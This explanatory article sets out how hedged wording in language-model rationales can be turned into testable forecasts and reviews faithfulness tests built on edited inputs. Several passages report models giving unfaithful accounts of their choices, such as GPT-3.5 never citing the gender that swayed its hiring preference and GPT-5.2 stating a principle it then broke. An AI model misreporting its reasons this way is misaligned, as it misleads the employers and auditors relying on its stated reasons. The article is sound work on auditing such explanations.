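# Converting hedged or graded language-model rationales into probabilistic predictions

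## What a qualified rationale claims and what an experiment can check

A large language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random according to probabilities it has learned from existing writing. A *rationale* is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer. The model may write it while working towards the answer or afterwards, when someone asks. An employer who screens job applications with a model, or an auditor who checks the screening for discrimination, would like to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones. A rationale's *faithfulness* is the extent to which it reports what actually drove the answer.

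Rationales often contain qualified wording, such as "mainly", "partly" or "may have played a role". Converting such a rationale into a probabilistic prediction means estimating from the wording how much the model's answers would change if one of the reasons were removed from the input, and with what probability. Someone can then remove that reason, run the model again and compare the results with the prediction.

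### Factors, edits and effects

A *factor* is a feature of the input that a rationale names as a reason, or could have named. When the input is a file of job applications, the factors include each applicant's experience and qualifications, and also things that hardly anyone would give as a reason, such as which application comes first. A *counterfactual edit* changes one factor and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the tester runs the original and edited versions many times each and compares how often a given answer appears. The *measured effect* of the factor is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points.

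*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a real measurement of this kind. Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script that contained a function for drawing random numbers. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, but the code does not use them as one. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The factor is the choice of names, the edit is the renaming, and the measured effect is 83 percentage points.

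The explanation in that case came from a second model that ran the experiments, whereas a rationale comes from the model under test, but both can be checked in the same way. The check is also limited. Karvonen and colleagues state that an explanation, in their sense, is a claim about a model's behaviour and does not describe the internal computation or training data behind that behaviour. They do not treat the explanations as ground truth, however compelling they sound, because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. Their evaluation labels all come from the outcomes of the edits.

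An edit can mislead if it changes more than it should. Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that alter several variables at once. They also filter out behaviour so unstable that any rewording shifts it, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. Deleting ten years of experience from a job application also shortens the document and may leave a gap that looks like unemployment. A tester could cut the ten years to two instead, but would probably get a different number because that edit tests a different comparison. The rationale "because of her experience" does not specify an alternative level of experience, so the tester has to choose one and state it.

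### The running example

In a fictitious case, a model compares two applicants and prefers candidate A in 24 of 30 runs. When asked why, it writes that it chose her "mainly because of her experience, partly because of her certificate, and her references may have played a role". A tester then removes each of these from her application in turn, then all three together.

| Version of the application | Runs preferring A | Rate | Drop in points |
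|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24 of 30 | 80% | |
| Experience removed | 9 of 30 | 30% | 50 |
| Certificate removed | 19 of 30 | 63% | 17 |
| References removed | 23 of 30 | 77% | 3 |
| All three removed | 3 of 30 | 10% | 70 |

Thirty runs is a small sample. If the model gives the answer at rate *p* before the edit and rate *q* after it, with *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), or about 11 points for each of the three single removals. A rough 95% interval for the effect of experience runs from 28 to 72 points, so experience clearly mattered. The intervals for the certificate (about −6 to 39) and the references (about −18 to 24) both include zero. The tester would need about 1,200 runs of each version for a drop of 3 points to be two standard errors from zero.

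The three single drops here add up to the joint drop, but the effects of real factors may not be additive. If either the experience or the certificate had been enough to secure the preference, removing one of them would have changed almost nothing, and only removing both would have shown that they mattered. A tester who made only single edits would then wrongly fault a rationale that named both.

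The table doesn't yet settle whether the rationale was accurate, because nobody can directly compare the word "mainly" with 50 points. A reader who sees the certificate's 17 points and accepts "partly" has already applied a *mapping*, a rule that assigns a number, a range or a distribution to a word, without stating it. If she would have accepted "partly" for both 5 points and 45, she learned very little from the word. If she would have rejected it for 5, she has a threshold somewhere, and other people can dispute it once she writes it down.

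An experiment can check part of the rationale by order alone. "Mainly" ranks experience above the certificate, and the rest of the sentence seems to rank the certificate above the references. Effects of 50, 17 and 3 points fit that order, but so do effects of 6, 5 and 4. An employer who read "mainly because of her experience" would have good reason to complain if removing the experience moved the rate by only 6 points, but a test of order would not detect the problem.

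Once its words have numbers attached, the rationale yields a *forecast*, a probability distribution over measured effects. A formula called a *scoring rule* can then grade that forecast against the outcome. Cruder tests avoid the problem by asking yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues build claims of the form "this edit changes the rate by at least 30 points", count a claim as true if the rate moved by 50 points or more and as false if it moved by 15 or less, and leave out anything in between. By that standard, experience just qualifies as a cause and the references do not. The test excludes the certificate, which had an effect of 17 points, even though a word like "partly" seems meant for middling effects.

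### Splitting the rationale into claims

The *reader* of a rationale is the person, program or other language model that applies the mapping. Before assigning any number, the reader has to break the rationale into claims that a tester can check one at a time. Each claim has five slots: the factor, the direction of its effect, the degree to which it mattered, the certainty of the claim, and the claim's scope (the answers it covers).

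| Factor | Direction | Degree | Certainty | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Towards A | "mainly" | empty | This answer |
| Certificate | Towards A | "partly" | empty | This answer |
| References | Towards A | "a role" | "may" | This answer |

The connecting phrase usually indicates the direction of a factor's claimed effect. "Because of" and "thanks to" imply that the factor favoured the answer, so removing it should lower the rate. "Despite a gap in her employment" implies that the gap counted against the answer, so removing it should raise the rate. The starting rate limits how large a change the experiment can show in each direction. In this example the rate starts at 80%, so removing a factor that favoured candidate A could lower it by up to 80 points, but removing one that counted against the candidate could raise it by at most 20, however strong the factor.

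The degree slot holds words about how much the factor mattered (*degree words*), and the certainty slot holds words about how probable it is that the claim is true (*likelihood words*). A slot stays empty if the model wrote no words of that kind. For example, a bare "because of her experience" leaves the degree slot empty and should not be recorded as "entirely because of her experience". What an unqualified "because" implies should be settled in the mapping, since a reader who settles it silently during the splitting hides a choice that others should be able to inspect.

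Scope causes more trouble than the other slots. The model wrote its rationale about one answer in one run, and a single answer has no frequency that could fall by 50 points. A tester who measures a rate over 30 runs is therefore treating the rationale as a claim about this input rather than about one run. That reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the reasons were much the same each time. The 24 runs that favoured candidate A might have come with 24 somewhat different rationales, some of which never mentioned the certificate. A broader statement, such as "I give most weight to experience", covers applications in general, so a tester has to check it on many applications.

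A qualifier before a list can be ambiguous. In "mainly because of her experience and her certificate", "mainly" may apply to the two factors together or to each separately. If it applies to them together, the edit that tests the claim should remove both. "The combination of her experience and her certificate" is unambiguous and also requires removing both. "Mainly" also implies a comparison, since a factor can only be the main one relative to others. The reader should record as a further claim that experience had a larger effect than the certificate, and a larger one than the references.

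### What silence about a factor implies

The rationale in the example mentions only three factors. The strictest reading is that nothing else had any effect, and the loosest is that the rationale implies nothing about other factors. Ordinary conversation supports a reading between these two. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the exchange calls for, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as the maxim of quantity. Someone who hears that the references "may have played a role" will assume that the speaker would have mentioned anything with a bigger role. On this reading, an unmentioned factor should have a measured effect no larger than that of the weakest factor mentioned.

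Suppose the tester also swaps the order of the two applications, and the rate for candidate A falls from 24 of 30 to 12 of 30. All three claims stated in the rationale may still be correct. But an employer who relied on it would not have expected changing the order to lower the rate by 40 percentage points, and leaving out the effect of order is a more serious fault than any misjudged "partly".

The joint removal cannot replace this kind of test. The order of the applications could matter a great deal while the three named factors are in place, even though removing all three lowered the rate to 10% and made them seem to explain nearly everything. Only editing the order would show whether it does.

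When a rationale doesn't mention a feature, it implies that the feature didn't affect the answer, but some wordings and instructions make this implication weaker. "Among other things" removes most of it. "Mainly" weakens it a little because it means something else counted too, and so does an instruction to answer in one sentence, because it forces omissions. An input also has far more unmentioned features than anyone could edit, so the tester must choose which ones to test, preferably before seeing any results. The sensible candidates are those whose influence would change somebody's trust in the answer, such as the applicant's name, sex or age, or the position of her application in the file.

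### Size, certainty, frequency and politeness

Qualifying words can express different things, such as the size of an effect ("partly") or the certainty of a claim ("likely"), and the same word can express more than one. Size and certainty are easy to confuse because both become numbers between zero and one and both make a claim sound weaker, but combining them into a single "strength" can make different forecasts look the same. Suppose one forecast is that removing the certificate will lower the rate by 17 points, and another is that removing it has a one-in-three chance of lowering the rate by 50 points and will otherwise have no effect. The expected drop is about 17 points in both cases. After enough runs, however, a result near 17 would support the first forecast and count heavily against the second, which allows only for results near 50 or near zero.

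"Often", "usually" and "tends to" express frequency, so they are part of a claim's scope. "Her kind of experience often tips the decision" is about a range of cases, and a tester cannot check it on one application. Removing experience might lower the rate by 25 points on each of ten applications, or it might lower the rate by 50 points on five of them and have no effect on the other five. The average effect is the same, but "often tips the decision" fits the second pattern better, and "always counts a little" fits the first. "Likely" can also express frequency. "Experience likely drove the choice" may express doubt about the cause of one answer, or it may mean that experience drives most choices of this sort.

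The remaining function of hedging is social. The overview *Hedging*, on the website of the European University Viadrina, names politeness as the motive linguists mention most often for hedging in speech. A softened statement spares the listener and protects the speaker, who can say afterwards that the claim was only tentative. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may tell the patient that it is "possibly" malignant. Her word understates her confidence, so a listener who converts it literally into a number will get one that is too low.

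Language models learn from text that is full of such softening, so their rationales can contain it even if nothing in the model corresponds to modesty or tact. In the running example, "may have played a role" could reflect real doubt about the references or just be a courteous way to end a list. A tester can look for the difference by varying the audience. If the model writes "mainly because of her experience" to an auditor and "partly because of her experience" to the rejected candidate, while the measured effects stay the same, the change in wording carries no information about their size. Politeness makes no prediction, so it gets no slot of its own, but it can fill the degree and certainty slots with words that do not belong there.

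### Approximators and shields

Linguists draw a distinction close to the one between size and certainty. It grew out of *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973), which uses that name for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff's list includes "somewhat", "mostly", "largely" and "often", along with strengthening words such as "very". (Here, *hedge* means only wording that makes a claim smaller, less certain or less committed.) Lakoff argued that many sentences are true to a degree, borrowing from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1. On his admittedly rough scale for American men of his day, a man of five foot seven is tall to degree 0.3 and a man of five foot eleven to degree 0.8.

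A degree of 0.3 differs from a 30% chance because it describes extent rather than uncertainty. If a man is tall to degree 0.3, measuring him removes all doubt about his height, but he is still only somewhat tall. Similarly, "partly because of her certificate" may remain the right description even if the tester knows the certificate's effect to the nearest point.

Lakoff's analysis of "sort of" shows that a degree word can have an upper limit. "Sort of tall" fits men of middling height best and doesn't fit a man who is really tall. It is true, or nearly so, that a chicken is sort of a bird, but false that a robin is, because a robin is a bird without qualification. "Partly" seems to have an upper limit too. If removing the certificate had taken the rate from 80% to zero, the rationale would have been wrong to say "partly" about the certificate, even though it named a real cause.

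The split comes from Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, a study of doctors' talk in a paediatric intensive-care unit. *Hedging* summarises it as a distinction between fuzziness in the content of a statement and fuzziness in the speaker's commitment to that content. In "His feet were sort of blue", "sort of" is an *approximator*, which changes what has to be the case for the statement to be true. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a *shield*, which weakens the speaker's commitment without changing what would make the statement true. Phrases that attribute the claim to someone else also act as shields. "According to the job description, experience counts most" commits the model to very little about its own reasons, so a reader should hesitate to extract any claim about the answer from it.

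In the running example, "partly" is an approximator and "may" is a shield. Finding no effect of the certificate over enough runs would contradict "partly because of her certificate", but finding no effect of the references would not contradict "her references may have played a role", because "may" allows for no effect. To learn whether a model uses "may" informatively, a tester needs to collect many claims containing the word and count how often they hold.

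*Hedging* questions what the distinction between approximators and shields achieves, and sides with the linguist John Skelton, who objected in 1988 that it "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract". In conversation, "it's a bit cold" (an approximator) and "it's cold, I suppose" (a shield) serve much the same purpose of making a remark easier to accept. The objection is fair for conversation, but it has less force when someone intends to test the statement, because an approximator changes the result to expect, while a shield changes how confidently to expect it.

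*Hedging* argues that no definitive list of hedges is possible, because whether an expression is a hedge depends on its context. Specialists also classify the same phrases differently. One classification described in the overview groups "to a certain extent" with "perhaps" as a sign of weak commitment, although in "to a certain extent because of her certificate" the phrase seems to state how much the certificate mattered. A program that searches for listed words and gives each a fixed meaning will therefore make mistakes, and the reader has to interpret the whole sentence.

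### Wording that fits more than one slot

"The preference is somewhat likely due to her experience" is ambiguous in a typical way. Grammatically, "somewhat" modifies "likely", so "somewhat likely" goes in the certainty slot and the degree slot stays empty. On this reading, her experience could have been decisive. But a hurried writer might mean that the preference is probably due to some extent to her experience, in which case "likely" goes under certainty and "somewhat" under degree. The measured drop of 50 points fits the grammatical reading but looks too large for the other.

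In "The preference may partly reflect her certificate," "may" expresses uncertainty and "partly" expresses degree, so the claim is that the certificate possibly accounts for part of the preference. The verb is harder to interpret, because "reflect" can mean that the certificate caused the preference or only that the preference agrees with what the certificate would suggest. "Is consistent with her certificate" names no cause at all. A counterfactual edit tests causes, so a reader who takes "consistent with" to predict that the preference will drop when the certificate is removed has added a causal claim that isn't in the rationale.

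"Probably the main reason was her experience" applies a likelihood word to a comparison, so it gives a probability that experience ranks first but leaves the size of the effect open. A factor can rank first with a drop of 10 points if the others produce drops of only 5. "Her references might have played a role" is ambiguous in a way that "may have" mostly avoids. It can mean that perhaps they did play a role, or that they would have done so in other circumstances, for instance if the two candidates had been closer. On the second meaning, the claim predicts no effect for the application as it stands, and testing it would first require editing the applications to make the candidates more alike.

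If two readings remain plausible, the reader can record both and weight them, for example by asking several people to fill in the slots independently and counting how many choose each reading. They should fill in the slots before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that candidate A lost 50 points when the experience was removed can easily decide that "somewhat" was only meant to modify "likely".

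## How existing tests treat qualified wording

Researchers were checking rationales against edited inputs before anyone tried to quantify the qualifying words. Comparing a rationale with a measured effect requires reducing it to something simpler than a sentence, which usually removes words like "partly" and "likely". Some tests record only whether a word appears in the rationale. Others record how often a factor is mentioned or where it ranks, and a few give the whole text to an observer.

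### Whether the rationale mentions the factor

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test, on which several later tests are based. A tester inserts a word or short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes but the rationale for the new answer contains none of the inserted words, the tester counts the rationale as unfaithful.

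In one example, a model classified whether a description of a man in a black suit supports, contradicts or leaves open the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Its answer was "leaves open". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradicts", which is sensible, but the rationale was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of "blue".

Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on several versions of T5-base, a small language model, using three datasets. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a second model trained to find insertions that change the answer. In the worst-scoring version for each dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the rationale for 37%, 52% and 59% of the inputs. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, since a more thorough search would probably find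 more cases. They also concede that an inserted word can shift the model's focus to another part of the input, so a rationale that omits the word might still be right.

The test only looks for a matching word, so degree words and likelihood words don't affect the result. "Because the suit is blue", "possibly because the suit is blue" and "the suit is blue, though this hardly matters" all pass. The researchers checked 800 instances by hand for paraphrases of the inserted words and found none, but that doesn't measure how strongly a rationale relies on a word it does contain.

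The test also ignores how much an edit changes the outcome, since it only considers edits that change the model's preferred answer. In the running example, adding the certificate to an application that lacks it would raise the rate for candidate A from 63% to 80%. The model prefers her both times, so the test never checks the certificate, and the model could call it decisive or leave it out without penalty. Adding the experience would raise the rate from 30% to 80% and change the preference, so the test checks only the claim about experience.

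### Correlating mentions with the size of the effect

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raised two objections to the Counterfactual Test. A model can pass it every time by repeating the whole input as its rationale, because the input includes the inserted word. The test also counts a change in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as relevant, but counts a change from 1% to 49%, which is 24 times as large, as irrelevant.

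They met the second objection by measuring the whole shift in the model's probabilities. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of answer *x* before and after the edit, the *total variation distance* between them is

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

with the sum running over all possible answers. When there are only two answers, this equals the absolute change in the rate of either one, so the distances in the running example are 0.50 for experience, 0.17 for the certificate and 0.03 for the references. The distance has no sign. A factor that helped candidate A and one that counted against her can have the same distance, so the difference between "because of" and "despite" is lost.

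To meet the first objection, they compared the mentions of influential factors with the mentions of uninfluential ones. Their measure, *Correlational Explanatory Faithfulness*, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the impact *I* of each edit and the "mention importance" *M* that the rationale gives to the edited factor:

CEF = Σ(*Iᵢ* − *Ī*)(*Mᵢ* − *M̄*) / √(Σ(*Iᵢ* − *Ī*)² · Σ(*Mᵢ* − *M̄*)²)

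The score runs from −1 to 1, and a rationale gains nothing by repeating its whole input. *M* can be any number that expresses how much importance the rationale attributes to the factor, so it can reflect words like "mainly" and "partly". The experiments use only a binary version, the *Correlational Counterfactual Test*, in which *M* is 1 if the inserted word appears in the rationale and 0 if it doesn't. Siegel and colleagues left rationales that assign weights to different features for future work.

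Reducing graded values to 0 and 1 can completely change a verdict. The table applies the formula to the four factors of the running example, one of which, the order of the applications, does not appear in the rationale. The graded values are arbitrary and only for illustration.

| Factor | Effect in points | Yes-or-no mention | Graded mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 50 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Certificate | 17 | 1 | 0.3 |
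| References | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Order of applications | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is −0.39 when mentions are scored as yes or no, so the rationale appears to be worse than one that picks its factors at random. It rises to 0.51 when mentions are graded, because the score then reflects that the rationale puts experience far ahead of the references. Omitting the order of the applications still lowers the correlation a good deal.

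Even a graded version would share the weakness of a test that checks only order, because a correlation does not change if every effect shrinks by the same proportion. Over the three named factors, the graded mentions correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects, but they also correlate at 0.98 with effects of 6, 5 and 4 points. The measure also uses only one number for each mention, so it cannot distinguish size from certainty.

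The experiments used Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023. When the largest model answered first and explained afterwards, the two tests gave conflicting results. Its rationales failed the Counterfactual Test least often on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, where 24% were unfaithful, compared with 29% on e-SNLI, the source of the blue-suit example. But the correlation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA rationales tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned both influential and uninfluential words.

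### Later versions of the correlation test

A year later, the same group (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models from 13 families in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* and found that larger and more capable models scored better on every measure they considered. They note that their theoretical results hold for any numerical measure of importance, but their experiments again record only whether the word appears. Their *phi-CCT* also reduces the change in the model's answer to yes or no, and correlates it with whether the word is mentioned. It reproduces most of the variation in the original scores without needing the model's probabilities.

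Siegel and colleagues point out that the rarer influential insertions are, the more heavily such correlations penalise mentioning an uninfluential word relative to omitting an influential one. This matters for hedged mentions because random insertions rarely change an answer. Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions, of which 10 change the answer. The model mentions 9 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 that had no effect, for a phi-CCT of 0.375. Now suppose it had hedged 19 of these 36 mentions with "may have played a role", and that only one of the 19 words had changed the answer. This would be a reasonable use of "may". If the model dropped all 19 hedged mentions, its score would rise to 0.56. Training a model on this score would teach it to leave out doubtful factors, even though a reader can learn something from a factor marked as doubtful.

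The second measure in the 2025 paper, *F-AUROC*, comes closer to measuring degree of influence. The researchers ask a model for both concise and comprehensive rationales, record what share of the influential words and what share of the uninfluential words each kind mentions, and combine these shares into a single score. A model scores well if it keeps the influential words when it has to be brief. If it does, a word's presence in the concise rationale is a rough sign of its importance. But getting that sign requires asking repeatedly for rationales of different lengths, so a reader who has only one rationale containing "partly" cannot use it.

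Two tests from 2026 still record each mention as yes or no. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* adapts the Counterfactual Test and the correlational test to models that also take images. It measures the shift in the answer on a continuous scale but codes each mention as 0 or 1. *Did the Model Use That?* has the model end its answer with a line listing the pieces of outside information it relied on. The tester then counts how often the model leaves out a piece that influenced the answer and how often it lists one that did not. The list cannot show that the model relied on a piece only partly. No extension found so far weights a mention by its wording.

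A test can produce a continuous score without measuring how strongly a rationale is worded. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) sorts earlier tests into those with pass-or-fail results and those with continuous ones, and adds a continuous measure called CC-SHAP. CC-SHAP estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to the answer and to the text of the rationale, then compares the two patterns. The calculation does not take the rationale's meaning into account. If "certificate" in the application made the word "certificate" in the rationale more probable, that contribution counts whether the wording is "mainly because of her certificate" or "not because of her certificate".

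Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and cannot measure faithfulness to its inner workings. This objection has limited force when a rationale is read as a prediction, because the prediction concerns only what the model will output after an edit.

### How often rationales cite a factor

A tester who collects many rationales for the same question can count how many cite each factor. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, built a measure called *causal concept faithfulness* on this count. In an example close to the running one, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its rationales for the original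 question cited traits or skills 85% of the time and age 62%, but never gender.

The measure has two ingredients. The *causal effect* of a concept, such as the candidates' ages, is the average shift in the model's answers when that concept takes other plausible values. Matton and colleagues measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*))

where *P* and *Q* are again the answer probabilities before and after the edit. The *explanation-implied effect* is the probability that a rationale presents the concept as an influence on the answer, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two across all its concepts. Because a few dozen samples per question give noisy estimates, the researchers fit a statistical model to the whole dataset at once, on the assumption that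 similar concepts have effects of similar size.

Despite its name, the "explanation-implied effect" measures how often a model's rationales cite a concept as an influence, not the size of the influence described. If the model writes "partly because of her certificate" in every rationale, the certificate gets the maximum value of 1, but if it writes "almost entirely because of her certificate" in half of them and cites something else in the rest, the certificate gets 0.5. A second language model judges whether each rationale implies that a concept had an influence. It can recognise a paraphrase or a denial, so this method keeps more of the meaning than a search for matching words. But each judgement must be yes or no, so the judge must somehow decide whether "may have played a role" implies an influence, and that decision counts as much as one about "mainly".

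Citation frequency may still contain information about a factor's strength. If a model tends to leave out weak factors, it will cite them less often. But an employer who receives a single rationale cannot see that frequency and can only judge strength from the rationale's wording.

The choice of divergence also affects which number would be correct for "partly". In the running example, removing the experience produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.58 (with natural logarithms), and removing the certificate produces one of 0.07. On this scale, experience had nearly eight times the effect of the certificate, but in percentage points it had about three times the effect. A reader who takes "mainly" to mean three times the effect of "partly" would therefore be about right in percentage points but far off in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

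### The order in which the model ranks its reasons

Ranking features comes closer to stating how much each one mattered. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families choose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and name, in order, the three client features that most influenced the choice. In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was and named the three most influential kinds of risk. The researchers then measured each feature's *necessity*, how often the output changed when they changed only that feature, and its *sufficiency*, how often the output stayed the same when they kept that feature and removed the others.

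The stated order of the features only partly matched the measured order. The average rank correlation with necessity was 0.35 for the adviser choices and 0.43 for the risk ratings, and with sufficiency it was 0.35 and 0.58. In 58% of the adviser choices and 26% of the risk ratings, at least one feature that the model had not named had a higher necessity score than the weakest one it had named. The omission of a feature was therefore a poor guide to that feature's influence on the adviser choices and a better guide for the risk ratings.

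Pawar and colleagues required the models to pick from a fixed list of feature names, which removes all qualifying words. They did this because the features and their rankings varied much more between repeated queries when the models could choose their own names. But the ranked list looks the same whether a model relied almost wholly on the client's age or gave three features nearly equal weight.

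Their comparison of different edits shows how hard it would be to assign a fixed effect size to each rank. For two Claude models, replacing a feature with the most different value available changed the output 62% of the time for the feature ranked first, 44% for the second and 32% for the third. Blanking the feature out changed the output 53%, 34% and 25% of the time. The order was the same under both edits, but the effect sizes differed. The effect sizes behind "mainly" and "partly" will also depend on the edit.

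### Claims with a stated threshold

The pipeline behind the animation-script example, which Karvonen and colleagues call CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), does put a number in each claim. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, searches the responses for unexpected behaviour. An agent then investigates each finding with about 10 to 15 edits, rerunning the model each time, and writes an explanation. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

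Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims of the kind described earlier, each asserting a change of at least 30 points in either direction. The 30-point threshold is near the middle of the gap between the cut-offs for false claims (15 points) and true claims (50 points).

Karvonen and colleagues set the upper limit high to reduce the influence of sampling noise, and the running example shows why. The certificate's measured effect of 17 points falls in the band that the evaluation leaves out. If candidate A had won 20 runs without the certificate instead of 19, the effect would have been 13 points, and the claim that the certificate mattered would have been included in the dataset and labelled false. If the true effect is 17 points, the measured effect will be 15 or below in more than two out of five repetitions. Near the upper limit, one more win for candidate A would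 have reduced the measured effect of experience from 50 points to 47 and removed it from the dataset.

Without the middle band, the test measures only whether rationales distinguish large effects from small or absent ones. A rationale that accurately used "partly" for effects between 20 and 45 points would get no credit for it, because the evaluation excludes those effects.

CHIVE does use probabilities. Another language model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and the claim and states the probability that the claim is true. The researchers score these probabilities mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all would not change the score. It therefore does not measure whether claims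 given a probability of 80% are true 80% of the time.

The researchers tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity help the predictor. The first is a model that answers questions about that activity, the second (a natural-language autoencoder) describes it in prose, and the third breaks it down into labelled features. None helped. With Gemma-3-27B as the model under study and Claude Opus 4.8 as predictor, the AUROC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor, the prose descriptions lowered the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

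The prose descriptions almost never stated causes explicitly. A judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of the 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Suggestive hints appeared for 47% of those claims and 30% of the claims in which it did not, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already infer from the conversation. When the descriptions changed a prediction, they usually moved it towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. A predictor given only indirect hints, as in a vague rationale, has to infer how much they imply, and here it seems to have treated them as a sign of little influence.

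These results are about tools, not rationales. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, with mixed results. But the template could also be used for rationales. A reader who sees "partly because of her certificate" could record how they interpret the wording by writing down the probabilities that removing the certificate shifts the rate by at least 10, 30 and 50 points.

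### Letting an observer read the whole rationale

The remaining approach keeps every word of the rationale. An observer reads it and predicts what the model will do on a different input. The more accurate the predictions, the better the rationale, and this property is called *simulatability*. Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced the version with edited inputs in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), using a language model to write those inputs.

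Their setup had two weaknesses, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It measured observers' accuracy only with the rationale, so nobody could tell how well they would have done without it. Some follow-up questions also depended on knowledge that the rationale could not supply. In one case, a model answered that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer would have to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

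Mayne and colleagues therefore have each observer predict twice, first from the model's original answer alone and then with the rationale as well. The *simulatability gain* is the difference in accuracy. They also divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the rationale and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points and the normalised gain is 30%, the share of errors that the rationale removed.

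The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The tasks included predicting heart disease from a patient's profile and choosing between two groups of pedestrians in an unavoidable accident. In most pairs, the second question was another real case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models served as observers. Rationales from every model helped the observers, with gains between 3.8 and 10.8 points and normalised gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own rationales also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

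This is good evidence that rationales as a whole contain information about a model's behaviour, but it does not separately measure what the qualifying words contribute. Each model answered each question once, choosing between two options, and each observer had to predict which one. An observer might read "partly because of her certificate" and have to predict the choice after the certificate is removed. If the observer thinks "partly" means the certificate added 5 percentage points to the rate at which the model chooses candidate A, the prediction will be candidate A. If the observer thinks it means 25 points, the prediction will still be candidate A, because the rate would be 55%. Both interpretations earn the same score, although only one can be right.

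Degree words can matter more when two features change at once. If the next candidate has less experience but a better certificate, the rationale "mainly because of her experience, partly because of her certificate" implies that the loss of experience will probably outweigh the better certificate. An observer who knew only that both factors counted would have to guess. The pairs in this study can include such cases, but an average over all pairs does not show how much the degree words contributed in those cases.

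The study also found that all five observers predicted wrongly after about 6% to 15% of rationales, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The stated principle was unqualified, so the observers had no reason to expect an exception. "Partly because I prefer not to intervene" would have given them one, but most would presumably have made the same prediction because they could name only one option.

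The outcome also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) took yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and altered them in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of altered questions. The other four followed linguistic rules, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact. One of these four, "scalar adjustment", changes the quantifier in the question, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", and does not deal with degree words in rationales.

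When language models acted as observers, the rationales raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. The accuracy of the 28 human participants, who read rationales from GPT-4, rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 700 human predictions in each condition. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Yet the participants' confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

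On the questions that people also answered, the language-model observer agreed with them only about 60% of the time, and for yes-or-no predictions at least half of that agreement could be due to chance. A rationale's simulatability therefore depends partly on who reads it. Two observers can interpret the same "likely" differently, and neither has to write down the rule they used, so when they disagree, a tester cannot tell whether the cause is that word or something else in the text.

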